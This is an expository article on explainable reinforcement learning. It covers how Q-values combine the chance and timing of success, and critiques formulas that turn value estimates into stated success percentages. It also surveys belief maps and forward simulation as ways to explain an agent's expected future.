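# How reinforcement learning agents explain their actions from their own value estimates

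## Value estimates and what it means to explain an action by them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many such programs learn a numerical estimate of how much reward each available action will bring. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make these programs understandable to people, and some work in the field turns the estimates into sentences such as "I turned left because that gives a 74% chance of reaching the table". It is an open question whether people understand such sentences better than the raw numbers, and whether the sentences are true.

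### What the agent learns

The program that acts is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. Many tasks end, for example when a robot reaches its destination or falls over, and one run from start to finish is an *episode*.

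Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a very small navigation task. Three squares lie in a line, with an exit beyond the first and a goal beyond the third. In every square the agent can step towards the goal or back towards the exit. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Leaving by the exit also ends the episode but gives no reward, and neither does any other step.

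What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so discounting favours shorter routes. One can also read γ as the assumed probability that the interaction continues at each step.

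The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the return to expect from the state as a whole, that is, the average of its Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. For the corridor with γ = 0.9, and an agent that plays perfectly after its first move, the Q-values are these:

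| Square | Step forward | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| First (beside the exit) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Third (beside the goal) | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The values in the table depend on γ. At γ = 0, every entry except the 1.00 falls to zero because the agent counts only the immediate reward. At γ = 1, both moves from the second square are worth 1 because either can still lead to the goal, so their values no longer show which way to go.

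The entries hang together through the *Bellman equation*, which for a perfectly playing agent reads

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action that follows. Stepping forward from the second square pays 0 and leads to the third, where the best action is worth 1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

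Nobody hands the agent this table. It starts with guesses, often all zeros, and corrects them as it goes. *Q-learning*, the best-known method, changes one entry after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information, and the learning rate, α, sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose the entry for the final step onto the goal has reached 1, the entry for stepping forward from the second square is 0, and α is 0.3. When the agent steps from the second square to the third, the reward is 0 and the best next value is 1, so the target is 0.9 and the gap is 0.9. The new entry is 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. On the next visit the gap is 0.63 and the entry rises to 0.459. Because value spreads backwards from the goal gradually, the entries can be far too low halfway through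 training.

A related method, *SARSA*, replaces the best next action in that formula with the one the agent actually takes next. The two methods differ when the agent explores, which it must sometimes do to discover anything. If the agent reaches the third square and then steps back to explore, Q-learning still updates toward 0.9, while SARSA, if the rest of the table is finished, updates toward 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. SARSA's values therefore describe the agent as it actually behaves, including when it explores, while Q-learning's describe an agent that always takes the best-looking action from the next step on. The same difference applies to any probability of success calculated from these values.

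A table can store Q-values for three squares, but not for every image a camera might take. The *deep Q-network*, which a DeepMind team published in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in an image and outputs one Q-value per action. It trains on stored past steps, and a frozen older copy of the network supplies the targets so that they don't shift with every update.

With a table, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. That guarantee does not hold in general with neural networks, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes cases in which the estimates grow without bound. Both tables and networks can also overestimate values, because taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance. In Murphy's example, a move leads to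 a state with many further actions, each of which gives a reward of −0.1 on average but varies widely. Some of these actions will have given high rewards so far, and the maximum picks those, so the move looks good even though it loses on average. Double Q-learning counters this by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

In all these methods, the agent chooses its actions directly from the values. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, or draws one at random with higher-valued actions more likely. *Actor-critic* agents instead use one network, the actor, to map the state to an action, and a second, the *critic*, to estimate values. In many versions the critic estimates only the value of the state, not of each action. The two networks often share most of their layers and have separate outputs. During training, the algorithm compares the result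 of an action with the critic's prediction and makes the action more likely if the result was better. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

### From a number to an explanation

*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that explains going left by reporting that the Q-value of going left is −0.181, an explanation that is pointless for anyone outside the field. That might well be the highest value available, but it is measured in units of reward, and the designer sets their scale. Doubling every reward in a task doubles every Q-value without changing the behaviour of an agent that always takes the highest-valued action. The sign doesn't show whether an action is good either, because designers of route-finding tasks often give a reward of −1 for every step, so −3 can be the value of a perfect three-step route, whereas in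 the corridor no correct value is below zero. To interpret −0.181, a listener would have to know the reward scheme, the discount factor and the values of the other actions.

Cruz and colleagues propose giving the chance of reaching the goal instead, which is 73.6% in their illustration. Both figures are invented to show the format. For real agents, they calculate the percentage in three ways, one of which applies a logarithmic formula directly to the Q-value. They tried these methods on simulated robots.

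A sentence of this kind is a *goal-driven* explanation, which states what an action should achieve. Most earlier work explained actions by features of the situation, in the form "I chose this action because of that part of the image". A feature-based explanation can reveal that a robot is reacting to a shadow, but not what its move was meant to achieve. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and finds 31 that explain a single action by its expected outcome, fewer than explain one by features of the state.

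Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that an agent without a model of its environment does not predict the effects of its actions and link them to a goal. It learns "a habit, rather than a goal". Its value table records that stepping forward is worth 0.9, but not where forward leads. They consider the distinction trivial for most applications, where there is only one goal. It matters more for explanations, because a person had to supply the information about the table or the charging dock, which the number does not contain.

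Explanations also differ in the question they answer. "Why did you go left?" is a plain question, and "Why did you go left and not right?" is a contrastive one. Miller and colleagues report in *Explainable AI* (2017) that most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation think every why-question is implicitly contrastive, because the asker has an unstated alternative in mind. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, *fact* for what happened and *foil* for what did not, and shows that the quality of an explanation depends on the foil. For example, being hot explains well why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain both equally well. Some scholars argue instead that a plain question has no hidden foil and calls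 for the whole chain of causes. On either view, a contrastive question is usually easier to answer, because the answer only has to explain the difference between the two cases.

Q-values suit contrastive questions well because the agent has a number for the foil as well as for the action it took. Being told that left gives an 85% chance explains little if right gives 85% too, but a good deal if right gives 38%. It is harder to know which foil the listener has in mind. An explanation can list every alternative when there are three doors, but not, as Dazeley and colleagues observe, when a self-driving car could have turned its wheel to any of countless angles. Cruz and colleagues call an answer to "why not right?" counterfactual, while other researchers keep that word for explanations of what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise.

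Papers in this area often call their methods "introspective" or "introspection-based". Dazeley and colleagues define introspection as using an agent's internal data for explanation, in contrast to inferring its reasons from outside observation. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) uses the term for computing chances of success from Q-values. "The agent explains its action" is shorthand for a procedure in which software reads a stored number, applies a formula and puts the result into a sentence that a person has written in advance. The term "introspection" does not imply consciousness or self-awareness. Cruz and colleagues had not yet automated the last step of the procedure, so they computed the percentages and wrote the example sentences themselves.

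### Three questions to ask of an explanation

A fluent explanation that includes a percentage sounds trustworthy even when it isn't. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that researchers on language-processing systems had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning process. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

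An explanation built from a reinforcement learning agent's value estimates can be faithful to those estimates without being faithful to how the agent chose its action, because the mechanism that picks actions may be separate from the estimates. The explanation also makes a claim about the world, which can be false even when it reports the estimates perfectly. There are therefore three questions to ask: does the explanation report the estimates accurately, did those estimates determine the action, and is the claim about the world true?

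An explanation should be faithful to the agent's value estimates, meaning that it correctly reports what they contain. A formula that converts a Q-value into a percentage can fail this test by adding information the Q-value does not contain, for instance by treating a certain but distant reward as a near but doubtful one.

A robot's explanation is accurate about the world if, when it reports a 90% chance of reaching the goal, it gets there about nine times in ten. Accuracy depends on how far training has progressed. Cruz and colleagues caution that a robot questioned early in its learning may give a wrong explanation, and that if the explanation seems coherent, it may create unjustified trust and lead people into unsafe situations. Accuracy also depends on the method. For the same move of a simulated robot, their three ways of computing the chance of success gave 4.76%, 14.60% and 22.67%.

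An explanation should be faithful to the policy, meaning that it identifies what actually determined the action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value meets this standard when it cites its Q-values. Whether an agent with a separate actor does so by citing its critic's value estimates is an open question, because those estimates helped train the actor but may not be used to choose the action.

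The usual test of accuracy for stated probabilities is *calibration*, which means how well they match the outcomes. A robot's reports are calibrated if it succeeds about 70% of the times it gives a 70% chance of success, and likewise for every other probability it reports. A single report cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated, because one success is compatible with both a 70% chance and a 20% chance. Calibration is also not enough to make reports useful. A robot that succeeds in 60% of its episodes and reports a 60% chance before every move is perfectly calibrated, but its reports never help explain why it went left instead of right.

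The answers to the three questions can easily differ. For example, a robot has to reach a charging dock by an east or a west corridor. It earns a reward of 1 at the dock and nothing otherwise, and its designers have set γ to 1, so a correct value is the chance of reaching the dock. Its critic's value estimates are 0.9 for east and 0.6 for west. The robot goes east, and its screen shows: "East, because it gives a 90% chance of reaching the dock and west only 60%."

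The critic contains exactly the numbers in the robot's explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the values. But boxes have been stacked in the east corridor since training ended. Over a hundred trips each way, the robot arrives 45 times by the east and 60 times by the west, so the explanation is inaccurate about the world and wrong about which way is better. It is also not faithful to the policy. When engineers swap the two numbers in the critic and start the robot from the same spot, it still goes east, because a separate actor network chooses the action. If the robot had instead looked up both numbers in a table and taken the higher, the swap would have sent it west, and the same explanation would have been faithful to the policy.

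## What a value estimate implies about the chance of success and the time to the goal

The robot in the charging-dock example could get its chance of arrival directly from its value estimates because its designers had set γ to 1. Most designers set γ below 1, which makes a Q-value depend on both how likely success is and how soon it comes. For simple tasks, algebra shows exactly how the two combine and how much a listener can infer about each from the Q-value.

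### Chance and time in one product

Take a task that pays a reward R on success and nothing otherwise, and that ends with either success or failure. Let p be the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. Let N be the number of steps that remain after this one until the reward arrives, so that the move onto the goal itself has N = 0. A successful episode then has a return of Rγᴺ and a failed one a return of 0. The Q-value is the average over both:

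Q(s, a) = R · p · E[γᴺ given success]

The last factor is the average of γᴺ over the successful episodes only. Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.9, and a robot succeeds 80% of the time, with N = 2 in half of its successes and N = 10 in the other half. The values of γᴺ are then 0.81 and about 0.35, which average about 0.58, so the Q-value is 0.8 × 0.58, or about 0.46.

*AC-Teach* (2019), a paper on training robots with help from imperfect teachers, derives the same product for tasks in which the agent keeps receiving a reward at every step after it reaches the goal. The continuing reward only multiplies all values by a constant. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) derives the product for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, where each written token is a step and success is a correct answer.

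Because the value is a product, the action with the highest Q-value may not have the best chance of success. Ayoub and colleagues construct a small example of this, to which one can add numbers. A cautious policy always succeeds, with N equal to 2 or 3 at even odds, while a risky policy has N = 1 but succeeds only 80% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the cautious policy is worth 0.77 and the risky one 0.72. At γ = 0.8, the cautious policy is worth only 0.58 and the risky one 0.64. An agent trained with γ = 0.8 would therefore choose the risky policy, and its explanation would be false if it claimed to have picked the option most likely to succeed.

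A discount factor close enough to 1 removes this problem. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies is finite and episode length is limited, any discount factor between some threshold and 1 gives the highest value to the policies with the greatest chance of success and, among these, to those with the shortest successful episodes on average. The threshold is about 0.86 in the example, but it differs from task to task, so a designer who picks γ = 0.9 out of habit usually won't know whether it is high enough.

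### When the value is a probability or a distance

In two special cases one of the unknowns drops out. With γ = 1, every γᴺ equals 1, and

p = Q / R

so a correct Q-value of 0.8 in a task with R = 1 means an 80% chance. The cost, as in the corridor at γ = 1, is that the value carries no information about time.

The other case is certain success after a fixed number of steps. Then Q = Rγⁿ, and taking logarithms gives the distance:

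n = log_γ(Q / R) = ln(Q / R) / ln γ

A Q-value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9 gives n = 2, so the goal is two steps after the current step. Explanations such as "the goal is six steps away" come from this calculation. *AC-Teach* proves that when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one state has a higher value than another if and only if the agent reaches a goal in fewer steps from the first state.

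Outside that case, n is only a rough guide to distance. If the robot from the first example never failed but N was still equally likely to be 2 or 10, the average would be 6, but the formula would give 5.2 because short routes weigh more heavily in an average of γᴺ. With the 20% chance of failure included, the formula gives 7.3 because it counts that chance as extra distance. At γ = 0.9, an 80% chance of success adds 2.1 steps.

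A designer who wants explanations in steps can get them more directly by giving a reward of −1 per step and not discounting. If the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, the value is the negative of the expected number of steps, even if the actual number varies between attempts. *DISCOVER* (2025), which is about choosing practice goals for agents, relies on this interpretation of the value. If there is any chance that the agent never reaches the goal, the expected number of steps is infinite and the interpretation no longer works.

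### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

If we treat γ as the chance that the episode continues at each step, a discounted value is also the exact probability that the agent reaches the goal before an imagined interruption. This differs from the chance of success, p, which ignores the interruption. An agent that needs N steps to reach the goal avoids interruption with probability γᴺ, so the probability of reaching the goal first is p · E[γᴺ given success]. The interruption comes after 10 steps on average at γ = 0.9, and after 100 at γ = 0.99.

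This reading is old and widely used. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses it for control problems in which a system must hit a target before it dies out: discounting adds an independent random clock, and the best policy is the one most likely to reach the target before either extinction or the end of the clock. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the ordinary value equation in the same spirit. With probability 1 − γ the agent gets only the immediate reward r, and with probability γ it gets r plus the value of the next state:

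(1 − γ) · r + γ · (r + V(s′)) = r + γ · V(s′)

A robot with a Q-value of 0.81, R = 1 and γ = 0.9 could therefore truthfully say that it would have an 81% chance of reaching the dock if each step carried a 10% risk of being cut off. Few listeners would want that condition in an explanation, and in most tasks no such risk exists. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that even where the risk exists, a single γ may describe it badly, because γ is the same for all states and actions, whereas a real risk of termination often depends on them.

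The imagined interruption can only lower the chance of reaching the goal, so Q/R is never more than p. A correct value of 0.81 therefore means that the chance of success is at least 81%, with no further condition. A time limit on the episode also gives an upper bound. With at most 10 further steps and γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies the reward for any success by at least 0.904, so a Q-value of 0.81 puts the true chance between 81% and 90%. With γ = 0.9, the upper bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

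### Separating the two with several discount factors

One number cannot determine two unknowns, but values of the same action at two discount factors can. Compare certain success at N = 2 with a 90% chance of success at N = 1. At γ = 0.9 both have a Q-value of 0.81. At γ = 0.99 the sure option is worth 0.980 and the doubtful one 0.891. If N is fixed, dividing one value by the other cancels both R and p, which leaves

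N = ln(Q₀.₉₉ / Q₀.₉) / ln(0.99 / 0.9)

This gives N = 2 for the sure option and N = 1 for the doubtful one. Dividing each option's value by Rγᴺ then gives the correct chances of success, 100% and 90% respectively.

When N varies, discount factors near 1 still give the average time. Ayoub and colleagues show that there

Q / R ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ) · E[N given success])

with an error that shrinks with the square of 1 − γ. The robot with an 80% chance and N equal to 2 or 10 has a value of 0.800 at γ = 1 and 0.754 at γ = 0.99. The value at γ = 1 is p itself, and the gap between the two gives an average N of 5.8, close to the true 6. The estimate is delicate, however. If the agent had learned 0.744 in place of 0.754, the average would come out as 7.

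All these values must also describe the same policy, so the agent has to keep its policy and learn the additional values for it. Cruz and colleagues do this by training a success value with γ = 1 alongside the ordinary Q-values. Training separate agents with different discount factors doesn't work because they may learn to behave differently, as in the example of the cautious and the risky policy.

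### The logarithmic transformation

The logarithmic formula for the chance of success needs no additional values, and its derivation begins with the distance. Cruz and colleagues treat any Q-value as the final reward multiplied by γ once for every step on the way, Q ≈ Rγⁿ, and solve for n as above:

n ≈ log_γ(Q / R)

They then turn the distance into a chance of success by dividing it by 2 · log_γ 10 and adding 1:

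P = n / (2 · log_γ 10) + 1

Dividing a logarithm to base γ by log_γ 10 converts it to base 10, so γ drops out of the formula. A factor for randomness in the environment, 1 − σ, completes it:

P = (1 − σ) · (½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

Finally, they clip the result, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

The formula for n follows from the definition of a Q-value if success is certain and the number of steps is fixed, and the change of base is an identity. The ½, the 1 and the base 10 are choices that the mathematics doesn't require. Cruz and colleagues explain that they chose the shape to fit the curves their two other methods produced, and that the ½ and the 1 shift it to where the probabilities are plausible. With these choices, a Q-value equal to the full reward becomes 100%, and one equal to a hundredth of it becomes 0%. A factor of ⅓ in place of ½ would have been equally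 justified and would have put the zero at a thousandth of the reward.

There is a more basic difficulty in the step from distance to chance. The formula for n assumes that the agent is certain to succeed, and the next line converts n into a probability below 1. The discount factor also comes back once one writes the result in terms of steps. At γ = 0.9 the formula amounts to

P = 1 − n / 43.7

so every additional step takes off 2.3 percentage points. At γ = 0.99 the divisor is 458, and a step takes off 0.2 points. Two robots that follow the same 20-step route without ever failing would give their chances as 54% and 96% if their designers had chosen these two discount factors.

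The agent does not learn σ. Cruz and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which a robot walks through rooms to a table. They set the probability that a move leads to the intended room at 0.9 and entered the corresponding σ of 0.1 in the formula. They note that in the real world the randomness may vary from state to state. The later version of the formula, in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), leaves σ out.

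Including σ in the formula is also questionable, since Q-values learned in a random environment already reflect its randomness. The factor also reduces the estimate by the same 10% however many risky moves lie ahead. If a route takes three moves and each has a 10% chance of ending the episode in failure, the robot reaches the goal 73% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the Q-value is 0.59, but the formula gives an 80% chance of success.

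### Testing the formula on cases with known answers

The table below applies the formula to cases where the true chance is known, with R = 1, γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.

| Situation | Q-value | True chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success at n = 2 | 0.81 | 100% | 95% |
| 90% chance of success at n = 1 | 0.81 | 90% | 95% |
| Coin flip for immediate success | 0.50 | 50% | 85% |
| 10% chance of immediate success | 0.10 | 10% | 50% |
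| Certain success at n = 20 | 0.12 | 100% | 54% |
| Certain success at n = 44 | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same Q-value but different chances of success, so no formula that uses only the Q-value, R and γ could get both right. The errors in the other rows are much larger and go in both directions. When the outcome is immediate but uncertain, the formula overestimates almost any chance, by up to 45 percentage points (a 22% chance becomes 67%). When success is certain but distant, the formula underestimates the chance, and it gives 0% beyond 43 steps.

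These errors matter most in contrastive explanations. An agent choosing between the coin flip and the certain success at n = 20 will take the coin flip, because its Q-value is 0.50 and the alternative's is 0.12. The agent would explain that the coin flip has an 85% chance of success and the alternative only 54%, when the true figures are 50% and 100%. The formula always ranks actions in the same order as their Q-values, apart from ties created by clipping, so whenever discounting leads an agent to prefer a quick gamble, the agent will describe the gamble as the safer choice.

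The published figures mostly agree with the formula. The 2022 paper pairs a Q-value of 0.621 with 89.7%, which is what the formula gives for R = 1. It also pairs 0.744 with 95.8%, where the formula gives 93.6%. In the navigation task with σ = 0.1, Cruz and colleagues report 85.93% for a Q-value of 0.8166, which matches the formula to within about a tenth of a point, but 22.67% for a Q-value of 0.1202, where the formula gives 48.6%. The last gap may arise because their results are averages over 20 agents. Averaging the agents' percentages can give a different result from converting their average Q-value, especially if some of those values were near or below zero.

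The choice of R can matter as much as the Q-value. Tasks without a fixed end have no final reward, so Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, set R to the largest reward obtainable in any single step. They trained nine agents on the video game *Space Invaders*, and all nine learned to shoot down the whole swarm of alien ships. The agents' average Q-values at the start of the game lay between 6.85 and 7.15, from which the formula gave every action a chance of success of about 68%.

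Those percentages imply an R of about 30, the points for a ship in the top row. But the game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points, and with R = 200 the same Q-values would have given 27%. The agents all succeed at the task, so neither figure matches their actual chance of success. Ayala and colleagues also observe that the percentages are too similar across actions to work well in contrastive explanations.

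### Penalties and guiding rewards

So far failure has cost nothing, but many designers punish it. With a reward of +1 for success, −1 for failure and γ = 1, the Q-value is p − (1 − p), so

p = (Q + 1) / 2

A Q-value of 0 then means a 50% chance, and −0.2 means 40%. The logarithmic transformation can't convert either value, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. It is also inaccurate just above zero. For a Q-value of 0.02, it gives 15% when the chance is 51%.

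The navigation task of Cruz and colleagues has these rewards, but with γ = 0.9. Discounting also makes the simple conversion, (Q + 1)/2, inaccurate, because it shrinks the reward for success and the penalty for failure by different amounts, depending on when each comes. For certain success at N = 2, the conversion gives 90.5% instead of 100%. Negative Q-values have no real logarithm, so Schroeter and colleagues first rescale them into the positive range.

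The figures Cruz and colleagues use to illustrate their idea, −0.181 and 73.6%, are real results. *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, 2023) traces both to an agent in a grid of twelve squares. The percentage is a success rate found by counting how many of the agent's past uses of that move were part of a successful episode. The logarithmic transformation could not have produced it from a negative Q-value.

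Combining a penalty for every step with discounting can cause a different problem. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1. At position 0, the agent can also push against a wall, which costs 1 and leaves it where it is. Walking from position 0 to the goal costs 15 in total. At a discount factor of 0.9, the walk has a discounted cost of 11.4, while pushing against the wall forever has a discounted cost of 10. The policy with the lowest discounted cost therefore never reaches the goal, even though the agent could get there. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that designers should optimise real costs such as time or energy, and end the task at the goal so that the total stays finite without discounting.

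Designers also add rewards along the way to guide learning. In another simulated task from Cruz and colleagues, a robot arm sorts six objects onto two tables. It gets 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last. It loses 1 for misplacing an object, which ends the episode, and 0.01 for every step after the eighteenth. A perfect run earns 3, which serves as R. The Q-value then combines the chance of finishing with credit for partial work.

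Suppose an arm places one object every three steps, with γ = 0.9. If it always sorts all six objects correctly, its value at the start is 1.12, and the formula gives a 79% chance of success. If it always misplaces the last one, and so never completes the task, its value is 0.78, and the formula gives 71%.

*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (Portugal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) uses a car-racing game whose reward scheme is even further from a single reward for success. The car earns points for covering the track and loses some as time passes, and the result is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the car accelerates without braking. A high Q-value may therefore reflect the bonus for accelerating as much as a good chance of finishing the lap. Clipping at 100% cut off part of the results, so the researchers replaced it with a scale that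 runs from the lowest to the highest value observed. A percentage on that scale shows where a value falls within the agent's observed range, not a probability.

One kind of guiding reward is harmless if the explainer accounts for it. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), with a score of 0 at the end of the episode, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. From any state s to the end of the episode, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(s), so every Q-value in s falls by Φ(s). The order of the actions stays the same, and adding Φ(s) restores the original values.

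Without this correction, the logarithmic transformation gives wrong results. In the middle square of the corridor, the Q-values of 0.90 and 0.73 correspond to estimated chances of success of 98% and 93%. A score of 0.5 for that square lowers the Q-values to 0.40 and 0.23 and the estimates to 80% and 68%, although the agent's behaviour and its actual chances are unchanged.

### The defence of an intelligible approximation

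The transformation is written as an approximation, and Cruz and colleagues describe their aim as "a plausible and practical means of explaining the robot's behavior". The formula is practical because it needs only the Q-values that the agent already has, and it works on any agent that learns them. Counting past successes requires a memory that grows with every episode, and learning success values requires a second table or network. Portugal and colleagues accept that learned success values give better estimates in their racing game, but recommend the formula for complex tasks or limited hardware.

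The other part of the argument is that listeners know roughly what a 60% chance is. Portugal and colleagues write that what matters in the racing game is that the user understands the agent's decision. Ayala and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how much the percentages make an agent's behaviour easier to understand.

This defence works for the ranking of actions. If the formula gives left a higher figure than right, the agent did value left more highly, and a listener who concludes only that is correct. The defence fails for the percentages, because people understand "85%" by taking it to mean success in about 85 of 100 attempts, and that reading misleads them in the coin-flip case.

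The formula's low computing requirements don't favour it over its alternatives either. When failure carries no penalty and only success is rewarded, Q/R is a lower bound on the chance of success and takes no more memory to compute than the formula. In a task without randomness, the distance n is already an intermediate step in the formula's derivation. A robot that never fails, with a Q-value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9, could correctly report that it will reach the table two moves after this one, instead of reporting a 95% chance of getting there.

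## What a single value hides, and methods that record more during training

A robot's chance of success and its distance to the goal don't show which route it will take. If a route through the kitchen and a route through the hall take equally long and succeed equally often, both have the same Q-value. To find out which future events a Q-value is based on, researchers either run the trained agent in a simulator or change the training so that the agent stores more than one number per action.

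### Two futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted explanations that name the future an agent expects, meaning the future states that contributed to its value estimate. They proved that the values alone don't always reveal these states, using a two-move task with no discounting. The first move goes up to state s₁ or down to state s₂ and earns no reward. The second move earns the reward and ends the episode.

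| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up, to s₁ | Up | 2 |
| Up, to s₁ | Down | 1 |
| Down, to s₂ | Up | 1 |
| Down, to s₂ | Down | 2 |

Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, because the best second move earns 2 after either one. The value of the starting state is also 2, which doesn't show whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that in any task with several optimal policies, no one can reliably reconstruct the expected future from the values after training. This rules out, for example, training a second program to predict an agent's behaviour from what earlier agents with similar Q-values did.

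How much the condition matters depends on what else the explainer knows. Someone who has the whole Q-table and knows where each move leads can predict most of the agent's moves. After a first move up, for example, the agent is in s₁, where up is worth 2 and down is worth 1, so it will go up again. The only move they can't predict is the first, because the values there are tied. In a task without ties, they could predict every move.

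Even when there is only one optimal policy, the same values can fit different best routes if we don't know where the moves lead. Suppose the first move up earns a bonus of 0.5. Going up twice is then the only optimal policy, and the first move is worth 2.5 for up and 2 for down. In a second task, the first move up leads to s₂ and the first move down leads to s₁. The Q-table is the same, but the best route is up and then down.

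Yau and colleagues also say their result proves that no method applied after training could generate such explanations. That claim is stronger than their theorem, which concerns what one can infer from values. A neural network contains much more information than its outputs, and some of it may be about the future.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such information in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on its internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than others that saw only the board. By altering the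 activity to represent a different plan, the researchers could steer the agent into carrying out that plan. Unusually, the agent's network processes each position several times before each move, so the result may not carry over to ordinary value networks.

### Running the policy forward

A simpler reply to the theorem is to let the agent continue in a simulator and watch where it goes. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that repeatedly applies the policy to a model of the environment, which the designers either know or learn separately. At each step, the method takes the most probable next state, which produces a single path. Classifiers then translate the states on that path into concepts such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".

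The method also answers contrastive questions, such as why the agent moves up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. It raises the Q-values of the actions the user named enough that the altered agent prefers them near the current state, and also simulates that agent. The answer lists the consequences that occur on only one of the two paths.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object that a single path can leave out most of what might happen. If each of ten moves has a 90% chance of going as intended, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. They add that small errors in a learned model accumulate from step to step. One can simulate many paths instead of one, but van der Waa and colleagues already worried about how much computation it would take to simulate several policies in large tasks.

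How well simulation works depends on the model. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it in Sokoban by predicting an agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, a program that plans ahead with a learned model, accuracy was 40% when the predictor saw only the current state and action, and 87% when it also saw MuZero's plan. For two agents that don't plan with a model, simulation in an accurate learned model was more than 87% accurate. When Chung and colleagues made the models worse, for instance by shrinking them or adding randomness that the models couldn't represent, accuracy generally fell more for simulation than for predictions based on plans.

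Yau and colleagues have a different objection, which applies even to a perfect simulator. A simulation shows what will happen when the agent acts, not what the agent learned to expect. The two can differ because the environment has changed since training, because the learning method overestimates values, or because the agent trained on an unrepresentative set of stored experiences. For example, an up-to-date simulation would show the robot with boxes in its east corridor getting stuck in more than half of its trips, but not why the critic still assigns east a value of 0.9.

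### Belief maps

To preserve what the agent learned to expect, Yau and colleagues have it learn a *belief map*, H, alongside the Q-values. For each action in each state, the map holds one number for every state and action that might follow. The number is the expected count of future visits, discounted by γ for each step they lie ahead. Whenever Q-learning changes a Q-value, a matching rule changes the map:

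new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + α · [ 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a\*) − old H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a), which records the current visit, in place of the reward.

In the corridor with three squares, Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.3 raised the value of stepping forward from the second square from 0 to 0.27 in one update. The same update puts two numbers into the belief map, 0.3 for the step forward from the second square and 0.27 for the step forward from the third. Only the step from the third square earns a reward, which is 1, so multiplying each number by the reward for its step and adding the results gives 0.27, the same as the Q-value. After many more updates, the two numbers approach 1 and 0.9, and the Q-value approaches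 0.9.

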